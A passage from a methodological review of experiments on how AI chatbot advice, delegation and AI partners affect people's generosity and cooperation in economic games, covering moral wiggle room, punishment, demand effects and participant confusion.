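| $6, $4 | 0.14 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

Taking money looked worse to the raters than failing to give it, especially when the dictator took only a little. The raters never played, so they could not have been justifying their own choices. Another 106 people then played either the standard or the bully version as dictators. Excluding the few who gave away more than half, 17% split the money equally in the standard version and 37% in the bully version.

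The method also helps to distinguish seeing a different norm from caring less about it. Krupka and Weber write the value of an action as βπ + γN, where π is the money it brings the dictator, N is its rating, and β and γ are the weights on money and on the norm. From dictators' choices, they estimated that dictators would give up $5.66 to take a very appropriate action instead of a very inappropriate one. In an advice experiment, a change in N would mean that advised people see a different norm. If N stayed the same but γ was smaller in the advised arm, the better explanation would be that advised people care less about the norm, although a smaller γ could also reflect an excuse that the ratings missed.

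One of their comparisons suggests how much a more respectable way of being selfish can matter. In an experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, dictators could opt out and keep the $10 without the recipient ever learning there had been a game. Raters scored opting out at −0.07 and keeping everything in the standard game at −0.80. At the estimated weights, that difference is worth about $2 to the dictator (0.73 × $5.66 / 2). When the option was available, average sharing fell by about half. A chatbot that suggests an acceptable way to describe keeping the money might have a similar effect.

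A researcher using this method has to decide whose ratings participants should match. If participants know that the others have all read the same advice, they can coordinate on whatever the chatbot wrote, even if nobody believes it. Paying them to match the ratings of people who haven't read the advice avoids this. Participants' own stake in the game seems to be less of a problem. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2014) found that dictators, recipients and outsiders gave similar ratings.

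### Advice as an excuse

People may also know the norm and look for a way around it. Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, gave dictators a choice between A, which paid the dictator $6 and the recipient $1, and B, which paid $5 each. In this baseline, 74% chose B, according to Spiekermann's *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (2013).

In the hidden-information treatment, dictators still knew that A paid them $6 and B paid them $5, but not what the recipient would get. The recipient's payoffs were equally likely to be the same as before or swapped, and if they were swapped, A was better for both players. Dictators could find out with one free click, but 44% did not click, and 86% of those chose A. Among those who clicked and found that A would give the recipient less than B, 25% chose A.

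Overall, selfish choices rose from 26% to 63%, according to *Seemingly altruistic behavior and strategic ignorance in a dictator game*. The shares above imply about 52%, and the difference probably arose because the groups were small and clicking rates varied between them by chance. The increase is large with either figure. Larson and Capra (2009) later confirmed the result in a double-blind version. In *Moral wiggle room and group favoritism among political partisans*, hiding the payoffs also raised selfish choices, by about 21 percentage points among people who didn't know their partner's politics.

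Another of Dana and colleagues' treatments is closer to taking advice. According to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006), two dictators decided together, and the selfish outcome occurred only if both chose it. Each was much more likely to choose selfishly than a dictator deciding alone. A chooser can also share the blame with an advisor, although an advisor, unlike a second dictator, cannot block the selfish outcome.

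Dana and colleagues conclude that many people share mainly because they dislike appearing unfair, to themselves or to others. But people may leave information hidden for other reasons. In *Evidence for multiple motivational accounts of willful ignorance in prosocial decision making*, Tho Pesch, Baumert and Fiedler (2026) gave the same participants several kinds of decision. Participants left the charity's payoff hidden 22.5% of the time when dividing money between themselves and a charity, and did so 20.4% of the time when dividing money between two charities, where they had nothing to gain. Even when one option was better for one charity and no worse for the other, 13.5% did not look at the hidden payoff. Of those who stayed ignorant when their own money was at stake, only 41% did so in that decision alone. The rest may have been avoiding a difficult trade-off or paying little attention.

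A reveal button would still be useful in an experiment on advice. If advised participants click it less often than unadvised ones, the advice may have given them an excuse not to look. To rule out inattention, the experimenter can add a decision between two charities. An effect of similar size in that decision would count against the excuse explanation.

Researchers can also ask what a stranger should do. Spiekermann describes an experiment by James Konow in which pairs of participants did equal amounts of work at arbitrarily different rates of pay. The better-paid person in each pair divided the joint earnings and kept 59% on average. These people then divided the earnings of two strangers in the same position. Of those whose choices could be interpreted, 39% favoured the better-paid stranger. A control group who had not first divided their own earnings split the strangers' money equally.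 Some people had apparently changed their idea of fairness to suit what they had just done.

If a chatbot's advice makes people keep more for themselves and also think a stranger should keep more, it has probably changed their view of what is fair. If only their own share rises, the advice more likely gave them an excuse or made them care less about others. Konow's result is also a reason to have some participants decide for strangers before deciding for themselves.

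### Do other people accept the excuse?

Advice is a better excuse for a selfish choice if other people accept it. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) had 60 decision-makers choose between 100 points for themselves and 60 points for themselves plus 40 for a carbon-offset charity. A hundred points were worth £4. Some first read advice to choose one of the options, written by GPT-4 or by a person who might earn a bonus if the reader followed it. Others read no advice.

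The experiment gives no useful evidence on whether the advice changed these choices. Leib and colleagues collected the choices only so that the later punishments would be real. With about 12 people in each of five arms, a difference between two arms would have to be around 40 percentage points to be statistically significant. The decision-makers also knew that others could punish them.

The main participants were 633 evaluators, a representative sample of Americans. Each received 70 points and could spend up to 20 to punish a decision-maker, who lost three points for every point spent. Evaluators learned whether the advice was selfish or prosocial and who had written it, but did not read it. Each evaluator judged all ten combinations of advice and behaviour, and the researchers drew 10% of evaluators and carried out one punishment from each. The table shows the average points evaluators spent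 punishing selfish choices.

| Advice before the selfish choice | From a person | From AI |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Prosocial | 6.21 | 6.03 |

Evaluators spent 5.41 points on punishment when the decision-maker had received no advice. Compared with that baseline, selfish advice reduced punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring prosocial advice increased it by about an eighth. Whether the advice came from AI or a person made no detectable difference, and the confidence intervals rule out a gap of more than about half a point.

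Part of this pattern may be a general dislike of people who ignore advice. Evaluators also punished generous decision-makers 0.5 points more if they had ignored selfish advice than if they had followed prosocial advice. The corresponding gap for selfish decision-makers was 1.8 points, so most of that gap concerns selfishness itself.

The excuse of having received selfish advice was worth only about 4 points, or 16 pence. If decision-makers faced the average punishment, choosing selfishly would earn them about 30 points more than choosing generously if they had received no advice, and about 34 points more if they had received selfish advice.

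Evaluators also divided responsibility on a scale from 0, where the decision-maker bears all of it, to 100, where the advisor does. When a decision-maker had followed selfish advice, the average was 37.8 for a human advisor and 35.7 for an AI. Evaluators therefore held the decision-maker slightly more responsible when the advice came from an AI, but did not punish them more. The difference in responsibility comes from an exploratory analysis. Evaluators could punish only the decision-maker, which may have led them to overlook the advisor when deciding how much to punish.

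These results show that other people partly accept advice as an excuse, but they don't show whether anyone seeks advice for that reason. An experimenter could test this by randomly varying whether evaluators will learn about the advice, and telling decision-makers beforehand which applies. If selfish advice has a larger effect when evaluators will learn of it, decision-makers are probably using it to protect themselves from blame. If the effect is the same either way, they may be using the advice to justify their choice to themselves, or it may have worked in some other way.

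### What transcripts add

After a live chat, researchers can also read the transcript. If the chatbot never mentioned the other players, its arguments are unlikely to have changed what the participant expected the others to do. The order of the messages shows whether the chatbot introduced a reason for keeping the money or repeated one the participant had already given.

To compare hundreds of conversations, researchers turn them into numbers with a codebook, a list of features with rules for scoring each one. For *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, one of the researchers wrote the codebook after reading 20 chats about the £97 donation. One item records whether participants stated their planned amount before the advisor wrote anything substantive. Another is scored 2 if they asked an open question such as "what should I do?", 1 if they asked only whether their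 own plan was good, and 0 if they asked neither. Other items record whether the advisor gave facts about the charity or justified its recommendation.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, scored all 294 conversations, and a research assistant independently scored 30 of them as a check. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

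The two coders agreed in 93% of cases on whether the advisor engaged with the task, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.63. Nearly all advisors did engage, so two coders who scored at random with the same frequencies would have agreed about 82% of the time. The actual coders agreed slightly less often (90%) on whether the advisor gave facts about the charity, but kappa was higher, at 0.78.

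The researchers dropped five items with a kappa below 0.60, and the other nine had kappas from 0.61 to 0.94. These figures are probably slightly too high, because the researchers used the same 30 conversations to choose the items and to report their reliability. They also left the amounts advisors suggested and the sycophancy codes out of this check, even though they had adapted the sycophancy instructions from ones written for single answers.

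None of the advisor's coded behaviours clearly predicted how far people moved from their first amount. Participants who asked more ethical questions changed their donations more, but this link was not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.09). Even a strong link would not show that the questions caused the change, since undecided people may both ask more questions and change their donations more.

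A researcher who suspects that a particular argument matters can randomly assign whether the chatbot may use it. For example, one chatbot could be allowed to discuss what other players usually do, while another is told not to. If the two change contributions by different amounts, the difference is an effect of allowing that argument. The transcripts show whether each chatbot followed its instructions.

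## AI as a partner, a delegate or another player's advisor

In most games that involve both people and AI, the AI plays the game itself, advises another player or decides on that player's behalf, rather than advising the person whose choice the researchers measure. These experiments show how people treat others whom they associate with AI, but not whether advice makes its recipient more cooperative. The findings still matter for advice, because when someone asks a chatbot how much to pay into a shared fund, the others who share the fund may know or suspect it.

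### Knowing that others may consult AI

Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI*, tested whether people cooperate less when they have no AI advisor but others may have one. The 241 participants, from the University of Bonn's subject pool, played two games online in groups of four. The first was a public goods game with 20 tokens each and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4. The second was a weakest-link game, in which each player divided 20 hours between a private project and a group project. A player who put g hours into the group project earned

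20 − g + 1.6 × (the fewest hours that anyone in the group put in)

points, each worth €0.10. If all four put in 20 hours, each earns 32 points, and if all four put in none, each earns 20. Every common number of hours is an equilibrium, because extra hours above the minimum are wasted and a player who goes below it loses 1.6 points for every point saved.

High effort in this game pays only if a player is very confident in each of the others. Suppose each of the other three puts in either 20 hours or none. A player who puts in 20 earns 32 if all three do the same and nothing otherwise, while a player who puts in none is sure of 20. Putting in 20 therefore earns more on average only if the chance that all three do so is above 20/32, or 62.5%. If each of them does so independently with a probability of 90%, that chance is 73%. At 85% each, it falls to 61%, and putting in none becomes the better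 choice.

Atella-Suri and Kube randomly assigned participants to three arms that differed in who could use AI. They predicted that possible AI use by others would lower contributions to the public good, because people would expect AI-advised players to be more selfish. They predicted the opposite for the weakest-link game, because AI might help other players see that everyone gains from working 20 hours.

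| Who may use AI | Participants | Average contribution | Average effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 81 | 9.53 | 12.62 |
| Some others, but not the participant | 80 | 7.39 | 10.40 |
| The participant and some others | 80 | 7.06 | 10.84 |

Among people who could not use AI, knowing that others might use it lowered contributions by 22% and effort by 18%. (Atella-Suri and Kube report about 29% and 21% because they divide by the lower average instead of the average in the AI-free groups.) Both differences are barely statistically significant. For contributions, the published standard deviations imply a 95% confidence interval from 4.4 tokens less to 0.1 more, so the true effect could be anywhere from zero to very large.

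The bottom two rows show how an ordinary experiment on advice could miss this effect. People in both rows contributed over two tokens less than people in groups without AI. But a researcher who only compared people with and without AI access in the mixed groups would find that access lowers contributions by 0.33 tokens and raises effort by 0.44 hours. Both differences are well within chance, so the researcher would conclude that AI access hardly matters. This comparison assumes that unadvised participants behave as they would if nobody had AI advice, which is false if they know that others have an advisor and change their own behaviour in response.

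To measure this spillover, an experimenter has to randomise twice, first to choose which groups have any AI access and then which members of those groups get it. Møller and colleagues assigned whole groups to arms in the flood game, so their results include the players' reactions to one another. But every member of an advised group had a chatbot, so the researchers could not separately measure how unadvised members of such a group would react.

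### What the suspicion changes

Only some of the beliefs that Atella-Suri and Kube measured fell significantly. In the public goods game, participants thought others would consider a lower minimum contribution appropriate (6.61 tokens instead of 8.64), but they expected others to contribute almost as much as before (7.28 instead of 7.79). In the weakest-link game, the effort they expected from others fell from 11.38 hours to 9.41, and the minimum they themselves thought appropriate fell from 10.98 to 8.85.

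Participants also filled in a contribution table. In the AI-free groups, 73% were conditional cooperators and 12% were free riders. Among people who knew that others might use AI, the shares were 80% and 13%. The possibility of AI use therefore did not turn cooperators into free riders, but it may have made them less responsive to others' contributions. For each extra token that others contributed, conditional cooperators added about 0.94 tokens in the AI-free groups and about 0.80 when others might use AI.

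Lower expectations explain little of the fall in contributions in the public goods game. Participants in the AI-free groups contributed, on average, about 0.7 tokens more for each extra token from the others. Expecting half a token less should therefore lower contributions by about 0.35 tokens, but they fell by 2.14. When Atella-Suri and Kube's regressions hold beliefs constant, the difference in contributions stays above two tokens, while the difference in effort in the weakest-link game shrinks to less than an hour and is no longer significant. Doubt about the others is a plausible explanation in the weakest-link game but not, on this evidence, in the public goods game. However, participants were asked what they expected of most people in the study, not of the three others in their group, so the question may have missed a specific distrust of the people who could use AI.

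Resentment could also explain the low contributions in the second arm. Participants there learned that a ban applied to them but not to everyone in their group, and people who feel unfairly treated may contribute less whatever the ban concerns. Participants in the third arm contributed just as little without this grievance, which counts against the explanation, but they could also consult AI themselves. An extra arm in which only some group members could use a calculator would help to separate the effect of resentment from that of suspicion of AI.

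Some suspicion would have been reasonable, because chatbots can give opposite advice on the same game. Atella-Suri and Kube asked each of two chatbots about each game 100 times. ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended contributing nothing to the public good in 95 runs, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended nothing in 43 and everything in 54. In the weakest-link game, ChatGPT recommended no hours in 81 runs and Gemini recommended all 20 in 95. A player who knows only that others may have asked "an AI" cannot tell which advice they received. Since a single low choice in the weakest-link game hurts everyone, that uncertainty alone could be a reason to choose fewer hours.

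### One player with an assistant

In *The Impact of Asymmetric AI Assistance on Decision-Making in Social Dilemmas*, Shen, Karpus and colleagues (2025) gave an AI assistant to one player in a pair and told both players who had it. The assistant was Llama 3 8B, a small open model. They analysed data from 484 people, who played either a trust game or a prisoner's dilemma. They describe an hourly payment but no payment for points, so the choices may have had no financial consequences.

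AI assistance had no significant effect on cooperation in either game. In the prisoner's dilemma, though, 28% of the assisted players appear to have cooperated, compared with 48% of players in the same role without AI. With only 44 and 50 people in the two groups, even this 20-point gap falls just short of significance, so the lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that the assistant did no harm. The assisted players' unassisted partners cooperated about as often as the corresponding control players (34% against 36%), but a drop like the one in Bonn would have been hard to detect here.

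Shen and colleagues conclude that unassisted players saw assisted ones as more competitive and less warm. The first claim has some support, because unassisted players in the prisoner's dilemma rated their opponents as more competitive than assisted players did (0.69 against 0.56). The second is doubtful. In the trust game, senders without AI rated receivers with AI 0.18 lower on warmth than the receivers rated them, but the gap was the same in the control group, where nobody had AI. The difference in roles probably explains the gap, since a receiver can take all 30 points and leave the sender with nothing.

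Receivers also expected less trust from a sender who had an assistant. About 82% of receivers in the control group expected the sender to trust them, compared with 53% when the sender had an assistant, but these groups had only 22 and 19 people. For receivers who had the assistant themselves, the paper's discussion describes a rise in this expectation, but its chart appears to show a fall to 43%.

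### When AI decides for the other player

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) studied how people respond when ChatGPT decides for the other player, who still receives the money. The 2,905 participants played a trust game, a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt, an ultimatum game and a coordination game. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum, and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. In the coordination game, two players each pick one of five planets and earn more if they match.

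In the arms where delegation was visible, each participant entered one choice for when the partner decided and another for when ChatGPT did. The table gives the averages for these 1,936 people.

| Choice | Partner decides | ChatGPT decides |
|---|---|---|
| Senders who trust | 74% | 62% |
| Amount receivers return, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma | 56% | 49% |
| Cooperation in the stag hunt | 76% | 70% |
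| Most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Offer in the ultimatum game, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |

People were slightly less cooperative with ChatGPT in every game. A real person received whatever ChatGPT earned, so the drop can't be explained by people reasoning that a machine has no use for money. Their caution was not always justified, since ChatGPT cooperated every time in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. In this version of the stag hunt, a player facing a cooperator earns 8 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so the 30% who defected against ChatGPT gave up 3 points each.

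ChatGPT was so cooperative that its involvement raised players' average earnings in both games, even though the humans cooperated less. Measuring only earnings would have made the delegate look like a success and missed the change in human behaviour. Participants were also reacting to a version of ChatGPT from January 2023, when only about half of them had ever used it. Those who had used it reacted no more favourably than the rest, but attitudes may have changed since.

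In a further condition, the partner could delegate secretly, and participants made one choice without knowing whether the partner or ChatGPT would decide. They behaved much like participants who knew they faced a person. They scored 0.71 on an index that combines all the choices by their effect on payoffs, compared with 0.69 for participants who knew they faced a person and 0.65 for those who knew they faced ChatGPT. Yet partners delegated 41% of the decisions in this condition, and participants expected delegation to be common. If participants had responded in proportion to that risk, the index would have fallen to about 0.67.

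The null result from Dvorak and colleagues seems to contradict the Bonn experiment, where the mere possibility of AI use lowered cooperation. The difference may arise because Dvorak and colleagues had no arm without AI. Everyone read about ChatGPT before playing, so if the presence of AI in an experiment makes people warier in general, participants may already have been less cooperative than usual towards humans. The question format may also have mattered. Entering one choice for a person and another for ChatGPT encourages people to treat the two differently, whereas participants facing secret delegation entered only one choice. If the results do conflict, the null result deserves more weight because it is based on nearly 1,000 people, compared with 161 for the Bonn comparison.

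People also delegated 38% of decisions to AI when their partner would know about it and 41% when their partner would not. The share was lowest in the stag hunt, at about a quarter, and was more than half for the decision to trust. But participants who delegated did not have to justify their choice in writing, so some may have delegated to save effort.

Partners may respond less generously when they learn that someone has consulted an AI, as they do when they learn that an AI has decided for that person. Telling the partner about the AI and advising the user are separate treatments, so an experimenter should vary them independently. A ChatGPT delegate that always cooperates may be a poor guide to what people do when ChatGPT recommends cooperating, because they are free to reject the recommendation.

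### The same model as advisor, coach and delegate

*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared these roles in one bargaining game. Groups of three traded coloured chips for nine turns. Each player had different private values for the colours, so a well-chosen trade could benefit both sides. The 243 participants each played three games in random order, and Gemini 2.5 Flash offered a different form of help in each game. The advisor recommended an action, the coach commented on an action the player had drafted, and the delegate acted for the player, who had no veto. Players could decline the help on any turn.

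When asked which they would use again, 44% of participants chose the advisor, 19% the delegate and 15% the coach. But the delegate seemed to help groups the most. Earlier groups without AI achieved 53.7% of the maximum possible gains from trade. Groups with access to the delegate achieved 8.4 percentage points more, compared with 2.6 for the coach and 0.6 for the advisor.

The researchers call the delegate's benefit significant in the abstract, but it is not significant after their own correction for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The benefit is also suspiciously large. In simulations where AI made every decision, groups did only 5.8 points better than the human groups, so it is hard to see how people who delegated about half of their offers could gain more. Chance or differences between the new participants and the earlier ones may have inflated the estimate. Such differences do not affect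 the comparison between the delegate and the advisor, because the same groups played with both.

Zhu and colleagues explain the advisor's poor results by a "human filter", meaning that people ignore or weaken good suggestions. People in the advisor games asked for help with only 55% of their offers, and they changed 29% of the offers the advisor suggested, more often shrinking the trade than enlarging it. But these changes did little visible harm, since accepted offers made with AI help produced a joint gain of 3.20 in advisor games and 3.29 in delegate games. The gap was larger for offers people made without help, which produced 2.68 in advisor games and 3.11 in delegate games.

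Zhu and colleagues suggest that the delegate's good offers also improved the trades that others proposed. Players who never used the delegate for an offer earned 22% more than the earlier human groups. This would be a beneficial spillover, unlike the harmful one in Bonn, but this difference, too, is not statistically significant after correction (p = 0.16). These players chose not to use the delegate, so they may simply have been better bargainers. The advisor games had about as many good AI offers, but players there who went without help earned slightly less than the earlier groups.

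Speed may also have put the advisor at a disadvantage. Gemini took over ten seconds to respond in a 60-second turn, which left players less time to read and consider its recommendation, while the delegate could act at once.

The game rewards skill at finding trades more than willingness to give something up, so it is weak evidence about whether AI makes people kinder. It is more useful as a warning against using a model's own play to predict the effect of its advice. Only 30.5% of players who consulted the coach about an offer changed it. Players who consulted it about accepting or rejecting an offer kept their original decision 96% of the time, so even a coach that played perfectly would have had little effect on those decisions.

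### The machine penalty

People often cooperate less with an AI player than with a human one, a difference known as the machine penalty. Measuring it requires care because machines may also play differently from people. Someone who defects more against a bot may dislike bots or may be responding to how that bot played.

In a 2019 study of a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues separately varied whether participants played a bot or a human and which they thought they were playing. According to Atella-Suri and Kube, people cooperated more with bots than with human partners, but not when they knew they were playing a bot. The label thus discouraged cooperation even though the bots' way of playing encouraged it. Experiments that show the same advice under different source labels isolate the label's effect in the same way. But these bots predate modern chatbots, and a partner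 that can discuss the game may overcome the penalty for being known as a bot.

*Playing Against the Machine* tests this with GPT-5.2, and its conclusion changed between two versions in the same year. Participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas. In each round, each player earned 30 points if both cooperated and 17 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 37 and the other earned nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average.

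Under these rules, a selfish player has good reason to cooperate with a partner that retaliates. If the partner cooperates in the first round and then copies the player's last move, cooperating throughout earns 5 × 30 = 150 points on average, while defecting throughout earns 37 + 4 × 17 = 105. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of at least nine games out of ten and then mostly responded in kind, so high cooperation with it need not reflect goodwill.

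The March 2026 version covered 126 people, who chatted with GPT-5.2 either before each game or before every round. It compared them with 108 people from a 2024 experiment by Dvorak and Fehrler in which humans played each other with the same payoffs. The table shows how often participants cooperated.

| | With GPT-5.2 | With a person, 2024 data |
|---|---|---|
| Chat before each game, games 1–3 | 79% | 60% |
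| Chat before each game, games 5–7 | 83% | 94% |
| Chat before every round, games 1–3 | 83% | 74% |
| Chat before every round, games 5–7 | 82% | 99% |

People at first cooperated more with the AI than with each other, but human pairs later cooperated more and came close to full cooperation. The March version concluded that people cooperate with AI without learning to trust it as they trust one another. However, the two columns come from different experiments, which differed in more than the partner. For example, people had 120 seconds to chat with GPT-5.2 before each round, while human pairs had 40.

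The October version, with 234 participants, added one arm in which pairs of people chatted before every round and another in which people played GPT-5.2 without chat. With the new human arm included, the machine penalty disappeared once people could chat. The account of trust also changed. In the last three games of the March version, an estimated 71% of people who chatted with a human before every round cooperated unconditionally, compared with 12% of those who chatted with the AI. In the October version, which pools all seven games, the estimates were 15% with a human and 40% with the AI.

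This reversal shows how much the conclusion depended on a borrowed comparison group. The new comparison is also imperfect, because the human arm ran in a different laboratory from the AI chat arms. Nor does the reversal establish that people trust AI more. The new gap in unconditional cooperation is not quite significant (p = 0.06), and these strategies are hard to tell apart when almost everyone cooperates. A person who always cooperates and one who would retaliate after a betrayal make identical choices until somebody defects, and fewer than one in six rounds in the AI chat arms came after a defection.

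Chat itself had a much larger effect, raising cooperation with GPT-5.2 by about 36 percentage points, from around half of choices to more than four fifths. The estimated share of participants who always defected fell from 40% without chat to almost none with it. The arm without chat also ran in the second laboratory, but a difference between laboratories is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

We shouldn't expect a similar effect from an advisor, because it has no next move to promise. In the chat arms, people and GPT-5.2 kept 94–98% of their promises to cooperate if the other did, but carried out only half of the threats they had a chance to act on. An experimenter could test how much of the 36 points comes from such promises by having people play GPT-5.2 without chat and giving some of them a separate advisor that makes the same case for cooperating but has no control over their opponent.

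## What can produce a false effect or hide a real one

Random assignment makes the arms alike on average before the experiment begins, but differences other than the advice can arise afterwards. Some participants may give more because they think the researchers want them to, and some in the no-advice arm may consult a chatbot anyway. The difference between the arms then no longer measures the effect of advice alone.

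### Advice that reads like an instruction

Participants know that the researchers supplied the chatbot, so someone who reads "consider giving half" may take it as a hint about what the researchers want and give half to please them. This demand effect pushes choices towards the chatbot's advice, which makes the advice look more persuasive than it would be outside the experiment.

Zizzo (2009), in *Experimenter demand effects in economic experiments*, argues that demand effects can be social, when participants feel pressure to please the researchers, or purely cognitive, when they are simply looking for clues about how to behave. Fleming and Zizzo note that people in an unfamiliar experiment may be especially sensitive to such clues. Zizzo considers demand effects a problem mainly when they push in the direction the hypothesis predicts, and recommends obscuring the hypothesis without lying.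 That is difficult in a study of AI advice, because a chatbot that recommends cooperation makes the hypothesis fairly obvious.

Demand does no harm to a comparison if it changes both arms equally:

observed effect = true effect + (demand effect with advice − demand effect without advice)

Experimenter demand, the pressure to do what participants think the researchers want, can produce a false effect when it differs between conditions. *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand* (de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth, 2019) gives the example of a dictator with $10 who would otherwise give $4 in either of two versions of a game. He guesses that the researchers want generosity in the first version and selfishness in the second, so he gives $5 in the first and $0 in the second. The researchers record a $5 effect that is entirely due to demand.

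To address this, they deliberately create demand and measure how much it changes behavior. In seven online experiments with about 19,000 participants, they added a sentence to the instructions of 11 standard tasks. In the weak version, participants read that the researchers expected people who saw these instructions to give more (or less) than they normally would. In the strong version, participants read that they would "do us a favor" by giving more (or less). The table shows the gap, in standard deviations, between people told "more" and people told "less".

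| Task | Weak message | Strong message |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 0.24 | 0.69 |
| Trust game, sender | 0.08 | 0.56 |
| Trust game, receiver | 0.29 | 1.06 |
| Average of 11 tasks | 0.13 | 0.6 |

In the dictator game, the average gifts were 32% and 38% of the endowment with the weak messages, and 25% and 43% with the strong ones. If the messages are stronger signals than any already in the experiment, the average gift without experimenter demand lies between the two figures in each pair.

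To apply this to advice, researchers need to test both messages on both advised and unadvised people. The lowest plausible effect is the giving of advised people told "less" minus that of unadvised people told "more". The highest is the giving of advised people told "more" minus that of unadvised people told "less". Suppose advice raises giving by 10 percentage points and advised people respond to the messages as these dictators did.

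| | Told "less" | Told "more" |
|---|---|---|
| No advice, weak message | 32% | 38% |
| Advice, weak message | 42% | 48% |
| No advice, strong message | 25% | 43% |
| Advice, strong message | 35% | 53% |

With weak messages, the effect of advice lies between 4 and 16 points, so the researchers can still conclude that advice raises giving. With strong messages, it lies between −8 and 28, so they can't be sure of the direction. In this example, the direction is clear only if the effect is larger than the gap between the two messages, which is about 6 points for the weak ones. In the £97 donation experiment, people advised by the AI gave less than people without advice, by about 5% of the prize. Even if that difference had been statistically significant, bounds as wide as those from the weak messages would have included zero.

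The extra arms are expensive, so researchers can instead repeat the task at the end with a message asking participants to change their choice in a particular direction. De Quidt and colleagues tried this with 999 people and found similar gaps. About 65% moved in the requested direction, 30% didn't move and 5% moved in the opposite direction.

The assumptions of this method are harder to meet when studying advice, though. A weak message is probably a stronger signal of what the researchers expect than ordinary instructions are, but it may not be stronger than several minutes of a chatbot recommending a choice. The message must also leave everything else unchanged. If the researchers write "we expect you to give less" just after their chatbot has recommended giving more, participants may doubt the chatbot, which would change the effect the message was supposed to bound.

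Whether a participant's wish to please distorts the result also depends on whom they want to please. De Quidt and colleagues point out that when an experimenter stands in for a real authority, such as an employer, the wish to comply may be part of what the researcher wants to measure. People may follow a chatbot at home partly because disagreeing with it feels awkward, so the measured effect of its advice should include that awkwardness, but not a wish to help the university running the study.

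### How large demand effects are in practice

Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024), in *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference*, tested whether an ill-intentioned researcher could create or eliminate a result by sending participants strong messages. In one task, which resembles the donation experiment, laboratory participants divided $20 between themselves and a food bank, sometimes with a matching donation. Without any message, matching raised the amount the charity received by $7.65. When participants both with and without matching received messages meant to counteract this effect, the difference was still $6.20.

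That effect is large partly because matching automatically doubles whatever people give. Matching had no detectable effect on the amount participants gave up, and on this measure the opposing messages produced a gap of $1.86 (p = 0.074). In larger online samples, Winichakul and colleagues could also produce a statistically significant false effect in a task about delaying payments, where they expected no true effect. So demand is unlikely to erase a large effect of advice, but it might create a small one, and most effects of undirected advice on sharing seem to be small or absent.

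Other evidence on demand effects is more reassuring. *No Evidence of Experimenter Demand Effects in Three Online Psychology Experiments* (2025), which had 2,254 participants and included a dictator game, found that revealing the hypothesis changed what people thought the researchers were looking for but not how they behaved. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, a review by de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), concludes that good design is normally enough and that bounding their size works well when doubts remain.

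These experiments tested short messages, whereas a chatbot can argue and answer objections. In the flood game, a fixed message recommending high contributions had almost no effect on how much people contributed. This is only weak evidence against the idea that people simply obey what researchers put on the screen, because contributions had little useful room to rise. A better comparison would be a longer text that makes the chatbot's arguments and names the researchers as its source. If that text moved people as much as the chatbot did, experimenter demand would be a serious rival explanation for the chatbot's effect.

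### Mistakes that look like generosity

In a linear public goods game, nobody can contribute less than the selfish optimum of zero, so every mistake by a selfish player looks like cooperation.

In 1995, James Andreoni tried to separate kindness from confusion by comparing the normal public goods game with one that paid participants by rank, so that contributing could not raise the group's total earnings. He concluded that about three quarters of participants were cooperative and that about half of those were confused about the incentives. Burton-Chellew and colleagues later found that people fill in much the same contribution table when their partners are computers, which don't benefit from the money.

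A chatbot that clears up such confusion could noticeably change contributions. Suppose a fifth of players choose at random and so contribute 10 of their 20 tokens on average. If a chatbot explains the payoffs and these players all switch to contributing nothing, the group average falls by 2 tokens. In a stag hunt, the bias can instead be toward more cooperation, because a player who learns that both sides gain from cooperating may become more willing to try it.

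Explaining a game's incentives might by itself lower contributions. In an experiment with 93 students in Munich, groups of three played a public goods game with 20 points each and a marginal per-capita return of 0.5. About half of the students read an extra paragraph explaining that contributing nothing always earns the individual the most, while the group earns the most if everyone contributes everything. Those who read it contributed an average of 8.02 points in a single decision, compared with 9.23 among the others. Over ten later rounds, the averages were 7.47 and 9.14.

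Neither difference is significant, and the researchers concluded that confusion is unlikely to explain cooperation. But in the single decision, they had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it was at least 3.81 points, or about 40% of the average contribution. If the explanation had lowered contributions by a quarter, they could easily have missed it. Many reported effects of AI advice are no bigger than that.

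The Munich paragraph is a good model for a neutral-explanation arm because it covers both what is best for the individual and what is best for the group. A text that mentioned only what is best for the individual would itself be advice. If average contributions were 9 points without advice, 8 after the explanation and 6 after a conversation with a chatbot, the explanation would account for 1 point of the fall and whatever else the chatbot did would account for the other 2. This assumes that the chatbot explains the rules about as well as the text does, which transcripts can help check.

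Control questions can measure understanding, but if researchers ask them after the advice and exclude everyone who fails, the advice affects who remains in the sample. A helpful chatbot would let some participants pass who would otherwise have been confused, while similar participants in the other arm would be excluded. Researchers should therefore apply any exclusions before random assignment, and can ask the questions again after the advice as an outcome. One question should ask directly which contribution would earn the participant the most. Paying for correct answers may not help much, since it made no significant difference in Munich.

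People who understand a game's payoffs can still disagree about what kind of situation they are in. Detemple (2024) found in *Thoughts about the Dictator and Trust Game* that participants perceived the same game very differently, depending partly on which game came first. An experiment that uses several games should therefore randomise their order. Bardsley suggests in *Dictator game giving* that giving may be an artefact of the experiment, because generosity can reverse when participants are also allowed to take money. If he is right, a chatbot that changes how much a dictator gives may have changed only what the participant thinks the task is about.

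### Participants who don't believe the label

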